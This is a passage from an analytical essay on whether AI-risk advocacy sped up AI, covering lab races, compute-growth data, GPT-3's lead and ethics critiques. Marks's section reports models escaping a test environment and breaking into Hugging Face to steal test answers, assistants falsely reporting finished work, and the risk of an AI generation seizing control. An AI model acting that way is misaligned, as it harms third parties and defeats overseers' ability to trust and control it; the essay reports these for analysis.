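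So far Belfield has been right that it would stay open. In July 2026, employees of rival labs together published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The community Belfield described is now much larger, and its members can still agree on an important issue.

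But "Pacing the Frontier" is a different kind of action from the Maven letter. The employees who signed it demanded nothing from their employers, several of whose leaders also signed, and they did not ask any company to slow down yet. The statement is impressive evidence that concern about AI has spread through the labs, but it gives little indication of whether employees could make a lab do something its managers opposed.

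Staff who leave can get attention. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Such attention may influence voters, but it does not give the remaining staff more power.

Lab employees may also lose power because they now compete with AI, and not only with the new graduates Belfield worried about. According to Nolan, Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code it was adding to its own systems. Marks, whose team at Anthropic studies how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly, expects the influence of lab employees to diminish rapidly as AI takes over more of the research. If he is right, the advocates placed their allies inside the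 labs during the years when employees had the most influence, and those allies may be able to do less in the future.

### Marks's reply to Ngo

Marks wrote the most careful reply to *What just happened?*, and he accepts part of Ngo's charge. As he read about Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have made the same ones. He agrees that if those choices made the world worse, he should change what he works on rather than hope that this time will be different. But he disputes that they did, because Ngo never weighed the harm against the benefits.

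To show that the benefits might be substantial, Marks describes how today's AI could have been worse. Current models could cause a great deal of destruction but mostly don't, though he admits that they sometimes cause a moderate amount. For example, OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Models might also have reasoned in a form people can't read, whereas they now write text that roughly describes their thinking, which developers can monitor. And they might have been brilliant at tasks with a measurable score, such as making money, but nearly useless for work like investigating why another AI misbehaved.

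Marks thinks it is very hard to do good alignment research without making AI more valuable commercially. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A programming assistant that ignores its instructions, or reports that it has finished when it hasn't, is misaligned and also less useful to customers. Fixing deeper problems will probably fix some of these faults too, and researchers often need to study the visible faults to understand the deeper ones. So we can't tell whether a piece of safety work did harm just from the fact that it helped to sell AI. Marks adds that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and only secondarily on alignment.

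This seems right to me as far as it goes.

But the answer also depends on the baseline, as another reader of the essay pointed out. It is implausible that AI is now worse aligned for its level of capability than it would be if no AI safety community had ever existed. It may well be worse aligned, though, than if the same people had refused to build products, because many of those who now improve Anthropic's models could have been doing safety research.

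Ngo agrees that many things have gone much better than expected, but he thinks the field "got lucky" in most of these cases. He warns against inferring from good results that the strategy was good. Marks accepts that the distinction matters and that there was plenty of luck, but he thinks some of the work was useful too.

His own examples seem to be a mixture of luck and deliberate work. Readable reasoning looks mostly like luck. Models reason in words because they learned from text, and chain-of-thought prompting spread even though some safety researchers had kept quiet about it. The models' restraint owes more to deliberate work, since developers train them to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions. But companies had their own reasons to do that training, because a model that regularly caused serious damage would bring lawsuits and regulation and be hard to sell.

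A commenter who posts as Raemon turned this into a general objection, arguing that companies will solve obvious problems without encouragement, so solving them early mostly helps the companies move faster. Raemon also argued that safety researchers add more when they work on problems that are hard to see and that no customer would pay to fix. One reply was that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not alarming enough for anyone to pause development until it is solved, in which case a head start still helps. Both points seem sound, so advocates can take credit for the head start and for any work on neglected problems that would not otherwise have happened, but not for all the good behaviour of today's models.

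Ngo also doubts that present good behaviour is much of a guide to the future. Marks hopes that each generation of AI will help people to make the next one safe. For this to work, no generation can seize control, and each must be capable and honest enough to help with its successor. Ngo objects that nobody can reliably measure how close an AI is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until the moment it failed. If so, neither side can yet know the final balance of benefits and harms.

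### The overhang argument

Some defenders go further and argue that speeding up AI was itself a safety measure. In the overhang argument, as Ngo's critics use it, how fast AI improves once it is close to being dangerous matters more than when it gets there. Researchers can learn most from models that already show worrying behaviour, and politicians are more likely to act when they can see such models. It could therefore be worth losing a few years while AI is weak to gain a few months once it is strong.

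Christiano's comparison between training runs costing $1 billion and $10 billion follows from this. Suppose companies could quickly raise $100 billion for a single run once they understood what it would buy. They could then increase spending a hundredfold almost at once if the first world-changing system cost $1 billion, but only tenfold if it cost $10 billion, and further progress would have to wait for better chips, better methods or more money. Christiano used the phrase "dry tinder" for the easy improvements that pile up while people neglect a technology and run out quickly once they pursue it.

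Ngo's simplest objection in *What just happened?* is that earlier work usually lets people do more later. Better models attract researchers and help write the next generation's code, so an early push can compound. Ngo adds that advocates were working to remove the shortages that were supposed to prevent this compounding, and that some had even tried to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas.

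His strongest point concerns a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates dramatically without any new chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, take it seriously. If it did happen, a limited supply of chips would not slow progress as the argument assumed it would, and efforts to use up spare hardware would have made it happen sooner.

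Marks conceded this part of the dispute, writing that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and citing the software-only singularity as the reason. Another reader, who had once found the arguments extremely convincing, now doubted that delaying the excitement over language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

The overhang argument still has defenders. One argued that even a software-only singularity would go more slowly with fewer chips, so it would be safer for it to start before companies had built more. That is correct if the growth of the chip supply doesn't depend on AI progress. But the same defender acknowledged that impressive AI attracts investment in hardware, which can undo the benefit. This is roughly what has happened since ChatGPT. If AI begins to improve itself in the next few years, it will do so during an enormous expansion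 in computing power that an earlier start helped to bring about. The overhang effect may be real, but it was a poor reason to hurry AI development.

### Should careful people lead?

A more popular argument is that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it should be somebody careful. A responsible lab ahead of its rivals could use the extra time for testing, show others how to work safely and advise governments with the authority of an expert.

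Marks defends a different claim. He thinks safety research inside a lab can do good, and he says he would generally be happy for every developer to have his results, which suggests that helping Anthropic win is not his main aim. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work is commercially valuable. But he thinks it very unlikely that someone who wants to improve the world should try to speed up their favourite AI company, and he suggests independent evaluators and government institutes among the better options.

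For careful leadership to work, the leading lab has to be more careful than its rivals and stay that way when caution puts it at a disadvantage. Its lead must be long enough to be useful, and the lab must be willing to give up some of that lead. It must also gain more time than it loses by provoking rivals to speed up. Finally, employees and donors need some way to tell a careful lab from one that only claims to be careful, since they supply the talent and money.

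Anthropic's early history shows how these conditions can conflict. Amodei has said that the company had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of accelerating the race. Ngo praises the decision. The race went ahead anyway, and OpenAI became the public face of AI instead. One reader of Ngo's essay suspects that Anthropic gave up much political influence by waiting.

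The argument fails badly when every contender believes it. Suppose there are two evenly matched labs, and each thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins at a careful pace and a 30 percent chance if its rival wins. Each then has reason to drop precautions to win, as long as its own risk stays below 30 percent. If both do so, the risk approaches 30 percent whichever lab wins. If both had kept to the careful pace, each would have had an even chance of winning and would have put the risk at 20 percent. Both end up worse off by their own estimates, even if neither is reckless or insincere.

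Coxon described something similar when he left Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said his colleagues understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no other company would act as responsibly. He is a critic explaining other people's motives, so his account does not prove what they believe. Ngo adds that Amodei had earlier led OpenAI's efforts to build larger models, and so helped create the competitor that Anthropic now cites as a reason to race.

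Ngo's remedy is for people to choose as if they were deciding for many others in the same position. Anyone tempted to race "because we're the good guys" would then have to ask what happens if every group that thinks well of itself does the same. A reader used the same rule to ask what would happen if everyone who worried about AI refused to work at a lab, leaving only people who didn't worry. The two cases differ because labs can all become safer by hiring more people to study how their models could go wrong, but they can't all be in the lead.

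The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to recognise the difficulty. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. They also said that the labs want a neutral body to verify that all of them are slowing down at once.

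## The view that chips, algorithms and money set the course

Some people doubt that early advocacy had the large effect that both its critics and its defenders assume. They think AI advanced because chips got cheaper, researchers found better methods and companies saw products they could sell. On this view, the books, letters and grants of 2014–2020 barely sped up or slowed AI development, and Google would have wanted better translation and search even if nobody there had heard of superintelligence.

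The view that chips, algorithms and money set the course of AI development can be roughly tested. If it is true, the main technical advances should have come from people with ordinary scientific or commercial aims, and several groups should have been close to each one. The growth rate of computing also should not have changed around the time advocacy took off.

### Where the main advances came from

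In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right label for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics processors of the kind sold for video games. AlexNet's success persuaded many researchers that a big network, plenty of labelled examples and cheap parallel chips could beat methods that experts had spent decades designing by hand. Google bought their small company the following year.

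Other groups were close. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had proposed using graphics chips for machine learning by 2005 and had trained image networks on them by 2006. A Swiss group had built networks with one more hidden layer than AlexNet and beaten every traditional method in a traffic-sign competition. The leading speech recognition labs had already turned to deep learning, and image recognition would probably have done the same within a year or two without the Toronto entry. Fear of superintelligence played no visible part in this work.

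AlphaGo is a harder case. DeepMind's program beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the following March. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it improved by playing against itself. It showed that a system could generate its own practice data and surpass the human players it had learned from, if somebody paid for enough computing. In the database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that grew out of Sevilla's project, the version that beat Lee used about 4,000 times as much computing as AlexNet.

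DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, and Legg had first heard of the idea from Yudkowsky, so the advocates' circle deserves some credit for AlphaGo. But Google paid for it. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, cost $35 million by a rough outside estimate, though it was not a commercial product. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the publicity may have justified the expense.

The transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017, has the clearest commercial background. Most earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, so engineers couldn't divide the work of training among many chips. A transformer processes a whole passage at once, calculating how strongly each word bears on the others. This made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text. The team tested the design mainly on translation, which Google had worked on for years. In 2007 Google had trained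 a translation model with about three times the computing that AlexNet later used. Figures in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) imply that in 2016 it spent about 350 times as much on a new translation system as the trend for language models would have predicted.

The transformer still needed training data, and labelled examples are expensive. In June 2018 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published a method called generative pre-training. They first trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books, which required no labels because the next word was already in the text. Then they adjusted the same network for tasks such as answering questions, using fairly few labelled examples. From then on, almost any text could serve as training material, and one model could be the starting point for many uses.

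*What just happened?* credits this first GPT mainly to Radford and Sutskever, whose work came before safety researchers at OpenAI pushed to make it larger. Other groups were again doing similar work. The Allen Institute for AI, headed by the sceptic Etzioni, had published a related method for pre-training on unlabelled text a few months earlier, and Google released its own pre-trained transformer, BERT, that October.

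This view explains the technical advances well. AI-risk advocacy had no obvious role in AlexNet or the transformer, and several inventors arrived at pre-training at nearly the same time. The view explains less well why labs spent heavily on particular ideas before anyone knew they would work. DeepMind did this with Go and OpenAI with language, and both labs had founders who took AGI seriously when most of the profession did not.

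### Did the growth in computing bend?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It's a useful measure of progress because more compute has usually produced better models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributes about two-thirds of the last decade's improvement in language models to greater scale, which leaves about a third for better methods and data.

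Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Epoch AI has since added many more, and its *Trends in AI* gives figures updated in November 2026.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All notable systems | 21 months | 1.5-fold | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2016 | All notable systems | 5.3 months | 4.8-fold | Sevilla and colleagues |
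| 2016–2022 | Notable systems, without the very largest | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2024 | All notable systems | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold | Epoch AI |
| 2020–2026 | Leading language models | 5.2 months | 5-fold | Epoch AI |

The big change came around 2010, four years before *Superintelligence*. DeepMind, founded that year, can't have been the cause. Its first well-known system, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, used less than a hundredth as much computing as AlexNet.

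A second possible break fits the dates of advocacy better. Sevilla and colleagues think a separate line of very large models began in late 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference and OpenAI's launch. Each used 10 to 100 times as much computing as ordinary systems of the time. But the first of these models was AlphaGo, a few months before OpenAI existed, and the early ones came from large companies with large budgets. Epoch AI's database also contains a Google language model from December 2014 that used nearly as much computing as the first AlphaGo, so Google may have been using this much computing before the conference.

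The break may not exist. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first picked out the very large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as much data. It tested whether growth had sped up, jumped or followed some steeper curve, but none of these patterns fitted notable models reliably better than one steady rate since 2010. Among the ten largest models at any time, growth slowed a little around 2018, but Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration in the wider group.

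Between 2009 and 2022, the computing used for language systems doubled every 4.8 months and for vision systems every 6 months, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. If the labs closest to the advocates had greatly changed the course of language models, computing for language should have grown much faster than for vision, where those labs did much less. Growth was also similar across companies. Epoch AI finds that the largest models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind each grew about fivefold a year and those at Meta about sevenfold, although Meta's chief AI scientist for most of that time, Yann LeCun, was a prominent critic of AI-risk arguments. However, rivals that copy one another will grow at similar rates no matter which of them started the trend.

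These comparisons can rule out a very large effect but not a modest one. At fourfold growth a year, bringing everything forward by six months would only double the computing used at a given date. Cottier notes that individual language models often lie ten times above the trend line, and the compute estimates may be off by a factor of two. An advance of six months, or even a year, could easily go undetected amid this variation and error.

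The total supply of computing power clearly surged after ChatGPT came out. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. ChatGPT also brought a great deal of money into the industry, but the size of the biggest training runs that year showed no obvious jump from its earlier trend. At fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest model would have used about 10²⁵ operations by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by that December. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, released on those dates, used about 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵.

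### How far ahead was GPT-3?

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, is the best single test of whether one lab could get far ahead of the trend. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

A gap in computing can be turned into a gap in time. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a lab whose largest run is *r* times smaller than the leader's will catch up with that run after *t* years, where

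*t* = log *r* / log *g*.

With a tenfold gap and fourfold growth, that is log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years.

OpenAI's actual lead was smaller. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The nearest known language model of 2020, a Google chatbot called Meena that was published in January, used about 1.1 × 10²³. That is a ratio of 2.8, or a gap of about nine months. Counting from January, Google would by this estimate have trained a model the size of GPT-3 by late October 2020, five months after OpenAI published.

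A growth rate measured up to 2024 already includes any effect GPT-3 had on the industry. Epoch AI also calculated rates from data before GPT-3, and got 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. Those rates put Google's date between August and December 2020. The runner-up is also uncertain. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) names Meena and GPT-3 as the language models that passed 10²³ operations in 2020, but gives the total for that year as two in one place and 11 in another. If there was a larger rival than Meena, OpenAI's lead was even shorter.

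How does this compare with what happened? Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates the first better model to December 2020, when DeepMind, by then part of Google's parent company, finished training Gopher. That is seven months after GPT-3 and fairly close to the estimate. Others took longer:

- The South Korean company Naver announced a comparable model in May 2021.
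- Microsoft and Nvidia followed in October 2021, with nearly three times GPT-3's computing.
- Google's own research division published PaLM in April 2022, with eight times as much.
- Meta completed the first deliberate copy of GPT-3 in May 2022, about two years after the original.

From Meena to PaLM, the computing Google used to train its models grew about 4.2-fold a year, almost exactly the general rate. So although PaLM looks late, Google seems to have kept to the trend and published a much larger model when it was ready. The formula estimates when a company could be expected to train a model of a certain size, which may be long before it chooses to publish one.

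### Why the dates can mislead

Without GPT-3, the world might have waited more than seven months longer for a similar model, because OpenAI's rivals knew about GPT-3 when they built theirs. OpenAI had already taken the project's biggest risk by showing that a very large language model was worth the money, and it had published a description of how to build one.

Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that his new colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier guesses that GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. If he is right, then without GPT-3, and with all else equal, DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher about 13 months after May 2020 rather than seven, with a range of eight months to just over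 two years.

Cottier also estimated in three ways how early GPT-3 was by the standards of the time. Based on the average trend for AI systems, a model of that size would have appeared 25 months later than GPT-3 did. Based on a trend line for unusually expensive systems, set ten times higher, it would have appeared two months later. A researcher who had trained large language models suggested about a year. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30, 50 and 20 percent, which gives an average of 11 months. This is close to the 13 months above, but that is weak confirmation, since he used the 11 months as a starting point when he estimated the effect on rivals. He thinks GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more than its competitors.

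Publication dates can also make rivals look slower than they were. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year after training it. Once GPT-3 was public, a team close to finishing a similar model would have had reason to hold it back and try for a better one, because coming second earns little credit. OpenAI had also delayed its paper for some months, and one of its senior staff later described worrying that another group would publish first.

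The largest difficulty is that the rivals weren't independent of OpenAI even before GPT-3. Rahman and colleagues call Meena "GPT-inspired", and Irving had come to DeepMind straight from OpenAI. Nvidia based its large model of 2019 on GPT-2. We can therefore infer something from all these dates about a world without GPT-3, but very little about a world without OpenAI. OpenAI also borrowed from Google, since every GPT is a transformer, which Google invented.

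### Hao's case against inevitability

The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that large-scale models were the product of one unusual company. She rejects OpenAI's frequent defense that AGI was coming anyway, so it had to build more powerful models to prepare itself and everyone else. In her account, the enormous models and the race to build them required billionaire founders, a peculiar ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, a combination that existed in only one place. "Everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable," she writes. Wink (2025), in a post about the book, reports that a Chinese researcher told her that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have got more than $1 billion without a clear purpose.

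Hao is right that the growth in computing isn't a law of nature. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of it to higher spending rather than better hardware. In the newest figures, the cost of training leading models rises about 3.5-fold a year, while each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before. Together these give roughly the fivefold growth in the table, and about three-quarters of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes from money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found slower growth in costs over a longer period, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, but even at that rate somebody had to approve a budget more than twice as large every year. The smooth curve is the result of many such decisions, which people could have made differently.

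Ngo replies that Hao underrates Moore's law when she says large language models could only have come from OpenAI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which for decades made computing steadily cheaper. If the price of a training run keeps falling, a university or a company without billionaire backers will eventually be able to afford one.

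This refutes the claim that only OpenAI could ever have done it, but other labs might have taken a long time. Suppose every other lab had refused to spend more than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. If chips had improved 1.5-fold a year, as they have since 2023, cheaper hardware alone would have taken nearly six years to close the gap, until about 2026. Better methods would have shortened the wait, but a delay of several years would have mattered a great deal to people who wanted more time to work on safety.

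A better reply to Hao is that other companies were already spending this much. Rough estimates put the training cost of GPT-3 at $4.6 million, about an eighth of the estimate for AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. So Google didn't have to wait for chips to get cheaper, but it didn't yet believe that a huge language model was the right thing to spend the money on. Ngo recalls that senior people at DeepMind expected AGI to need some kind of body, even a simulated one, and paid relatively little attention to the first two GPTs. This supports a weaker version of Hao's argument, in which OpenAI's unusual convictions brought large language models forward by perhaps a year or two. The stronger version, in which nobody else would have built them, is hard to reconcile with Meena, or with how quickly Google and others moved once they were interested.

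Her account is more persuasive about the scale of the race that followed. Several companies with good language models might have kept them inside search engines and translation tools for years. The slow fall in the price of computing doesn't explain the timing of the surge in chip sales, which came after a product launch.

### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be plans that other groups made before they could have been reacting to OpenAI. Some published work suggests that such plans existed. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that the performance of neural networks improves predictably with scale, more than two years before OpenAI's better-known paper on the subject. In June 2020, a month after GPT-3 and too soon to be a response, Google published a translation model with 600 billion parameters. The model used only a small part of its network for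 each word, so it needed much less computing than a model of that size normally would. Still, Google was clearly willing to build very large language systems for its own purposes.

Neither project was a general model that could write, answer questions and program. To know whether one was coming, historians would need internal records from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Baidu, such as budget requests, reservations of computing time and minutes of meetings where managers approved or rejected a large language model. A plan from early 2020 could be a reaction to GPT-2, but one from before June 2018 would be good evidence that OpenAI wasn't needed. If the records showed managers rejecting engineers' requests for money year after year, Hao's argument would be the stronger one.

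## The criticism that advocacy favoured distant risks and large companies

Advocacy could have changed the course of AI without making it arrive sooner or later. Many scholars of AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, think advocacy did this by steering attention, money and authority towards speculative catastrophes and the companies that claimed to be preventing them.

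The criticism combines three claims. The warnings may have drawn people's attention away from present harms. Donors and governments may have moved money away from researchers who work on those harms. Talk of AI's enormous power may have served as free advertising for the companies that sell it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true even if the other two were false.

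### The ethics scholars' case

The best-known version of this criticism is "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru says Google fired her over her concerns about language models, and Torres used to belong to the movement the paper criticises. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism, transhumanism (the wish to radically enhance humans with technology) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions). On a page of the same name from DAIR, Gebru's research institute, the two trace the goal of building AGI to the British and American eugenics movement. They argue that people pursuing this goal use the language of safety to escape accountability.

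An idea's origins are weak evidence about its effects, but Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on them. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, explains that they think engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for. The makers of a translation tool can check its translations, but nobody can list the tests for a product that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that the pursuit of AGI produces unsafe products, while the "safety" label lets companies present themselves as humanity's guardians.

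Gebru describes the change from her own experience in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a conversation with Torres. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had told her about an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel called AI the most important thing to work on. She found this ridiculous, but people with such views were on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. By the time of the conversation, she thought they were at the forefront of its funding. She also recalls Hinton telling CNN that her concerns were minuscule compared with his. Torres remembers that the movement once struggled to interest Hinton and Bengio in superintelligence. Gebru links Bengio's change of mind to his talks with Tegmark, though language models were also improving quickly at the time.

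Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is too broad for judging AI-risk advocacy. Jaiswal's list of the bundle's billionaire backers includes Tallinn and Moskovitz, who funded work on AI risk, but also Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance faster. Torres replies that the two camps share a vision of utopia and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. But that disagreement distinguishes those who warn about AI from those who promote it, so the influence of the whole bundle is weak evidence of the influence of the warnings.

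Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, make a narrower argument about a community that sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and ends up building language models at a company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. The same community gives her a moral purpose, a career and standards for judging evidence.

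This closeness, which Belfield counted as a source of influence, may also keep mistakes from being corrected. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers lost some of academia's strengths along with its flaws. One of those strengths is peer review by people who don't share the author's assumptions. The forums do publish harsh criticism, including Ngo's and Dai's, but both critics already agreed that superintelligence was the problem.

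AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, objects to arithmetic like Bostrom's, in which a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs a billion present lives. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that long-term risks matter, but objects that the probabilities come from experts' opinions rather than repeated trials and that the arithmetic has no place for rights that nobody may trade away. Loi and colleagues also suspect that this approach favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. It might overlook, for example, that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could prevent countries from cooperating against a threat to everyone's survival. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

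### Did the warnings distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disagrees with them, points out that existential risk had by then come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Existential risk had clearly gained attention, but that doesn't show that present harms were getting less than before.

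The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

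The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings of *immediate* risks, compared with the control group. A negative number would suggest distraction. The P value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
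|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause the harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause the harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause the harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if it happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if it happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

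The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, and its P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. The unadjusted P value there was 0.45, which implies a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained among their main worries even after they read about extinction.

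The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates these results when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through a year of such warnings. They also let participants rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas editors, ministers and foundations have to choose how to use limited space, time and money. The critics are mostly worried about these decision-makers, whom the experiments did not study.

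Other evidence also suggests, though, that the critics overestimate the warnings' effect on the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, find that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI. If they are right, the advocates failed to hold the public's attention.

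### Does separation show diversion?

AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1 percent were within one field. Randomly reshuffling the safety and ethics labels did not produce such a strong divide.

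Other figures from the study make the divide look less severe. About half of the 4,564 authors on the map had used terms from both fields. But the 83.1 percent is consistent with the separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) only if the calculation excludes these mixed authors or assigns each to one side. Roytburg and Miller also found that 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was 86.4 percent, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. Ethics researchers are also poorly connected to one another. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs but only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs.

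Even a deep divide would not show that one field had grown at the other's expense. The data start in 2020, after most of the early advocacy, so they include no earlier period for comparison. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the two fields to different origins. Research on fairness grew out of data mining and was spurred by legal arguments and a journalistic investigation of racial bias in software used for pretrial detention, while AI safety grew out of worries about machines that people could not control. Andrus and colleagues found that a third field, on robots and other systems that work alongside people, was just as isolated. Nobody accuses that field of taking attention from ethics, so a field can evidently be isolated without having taken attention from another.

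The papers also don't suggest that ethics research declined, since the safety and ethics fields published almost equal numbers. The sample slightly favours ethics, because two of its three specialist conferences are devoted to the subject. Many of the "safety" papers also have little to do with extinction, as the search terms included robustness and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules.

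Advocates mainly reply by pointing to this overlap, arguing that the two concerns need many of the same methods and remedies. Tools for seeing inside a model can help reveal racial bias as well as hidden goals, and independent audits can look for both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) partly support this reply in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the most common concern was how systems cope with faulty or unusual data, which is already a problem for hospitals and banks. But they searched for any work on making AI safe or robust, much of which owed nothing to advocacy, and they excluded most forum posts. They also worry that tying safety to extinction drives away researchers who would otherwise help.

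People who share methods can still disagree about what to do first. Gebru responded to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development by pointing to exploited workers, creative people whose work companies had taken, and refugees facing AI at borders. Better tools for controlling a model would help these people very little, because the model may already do exactly what the company or border force wants. Loi and colleagues accept that near-term and long-term work could inform each other, but they think this fails when one side believes that its own problem outweighs all others.

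### Did safety take money from ethics?

The critics can point to large sums. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research. Gebru cites the hundreds of millions of dollars that Anthropic received from effective altruists, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. Ahmed and colleagues also cite the Future Fund, a grant programme linked to his exchange, FTX. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

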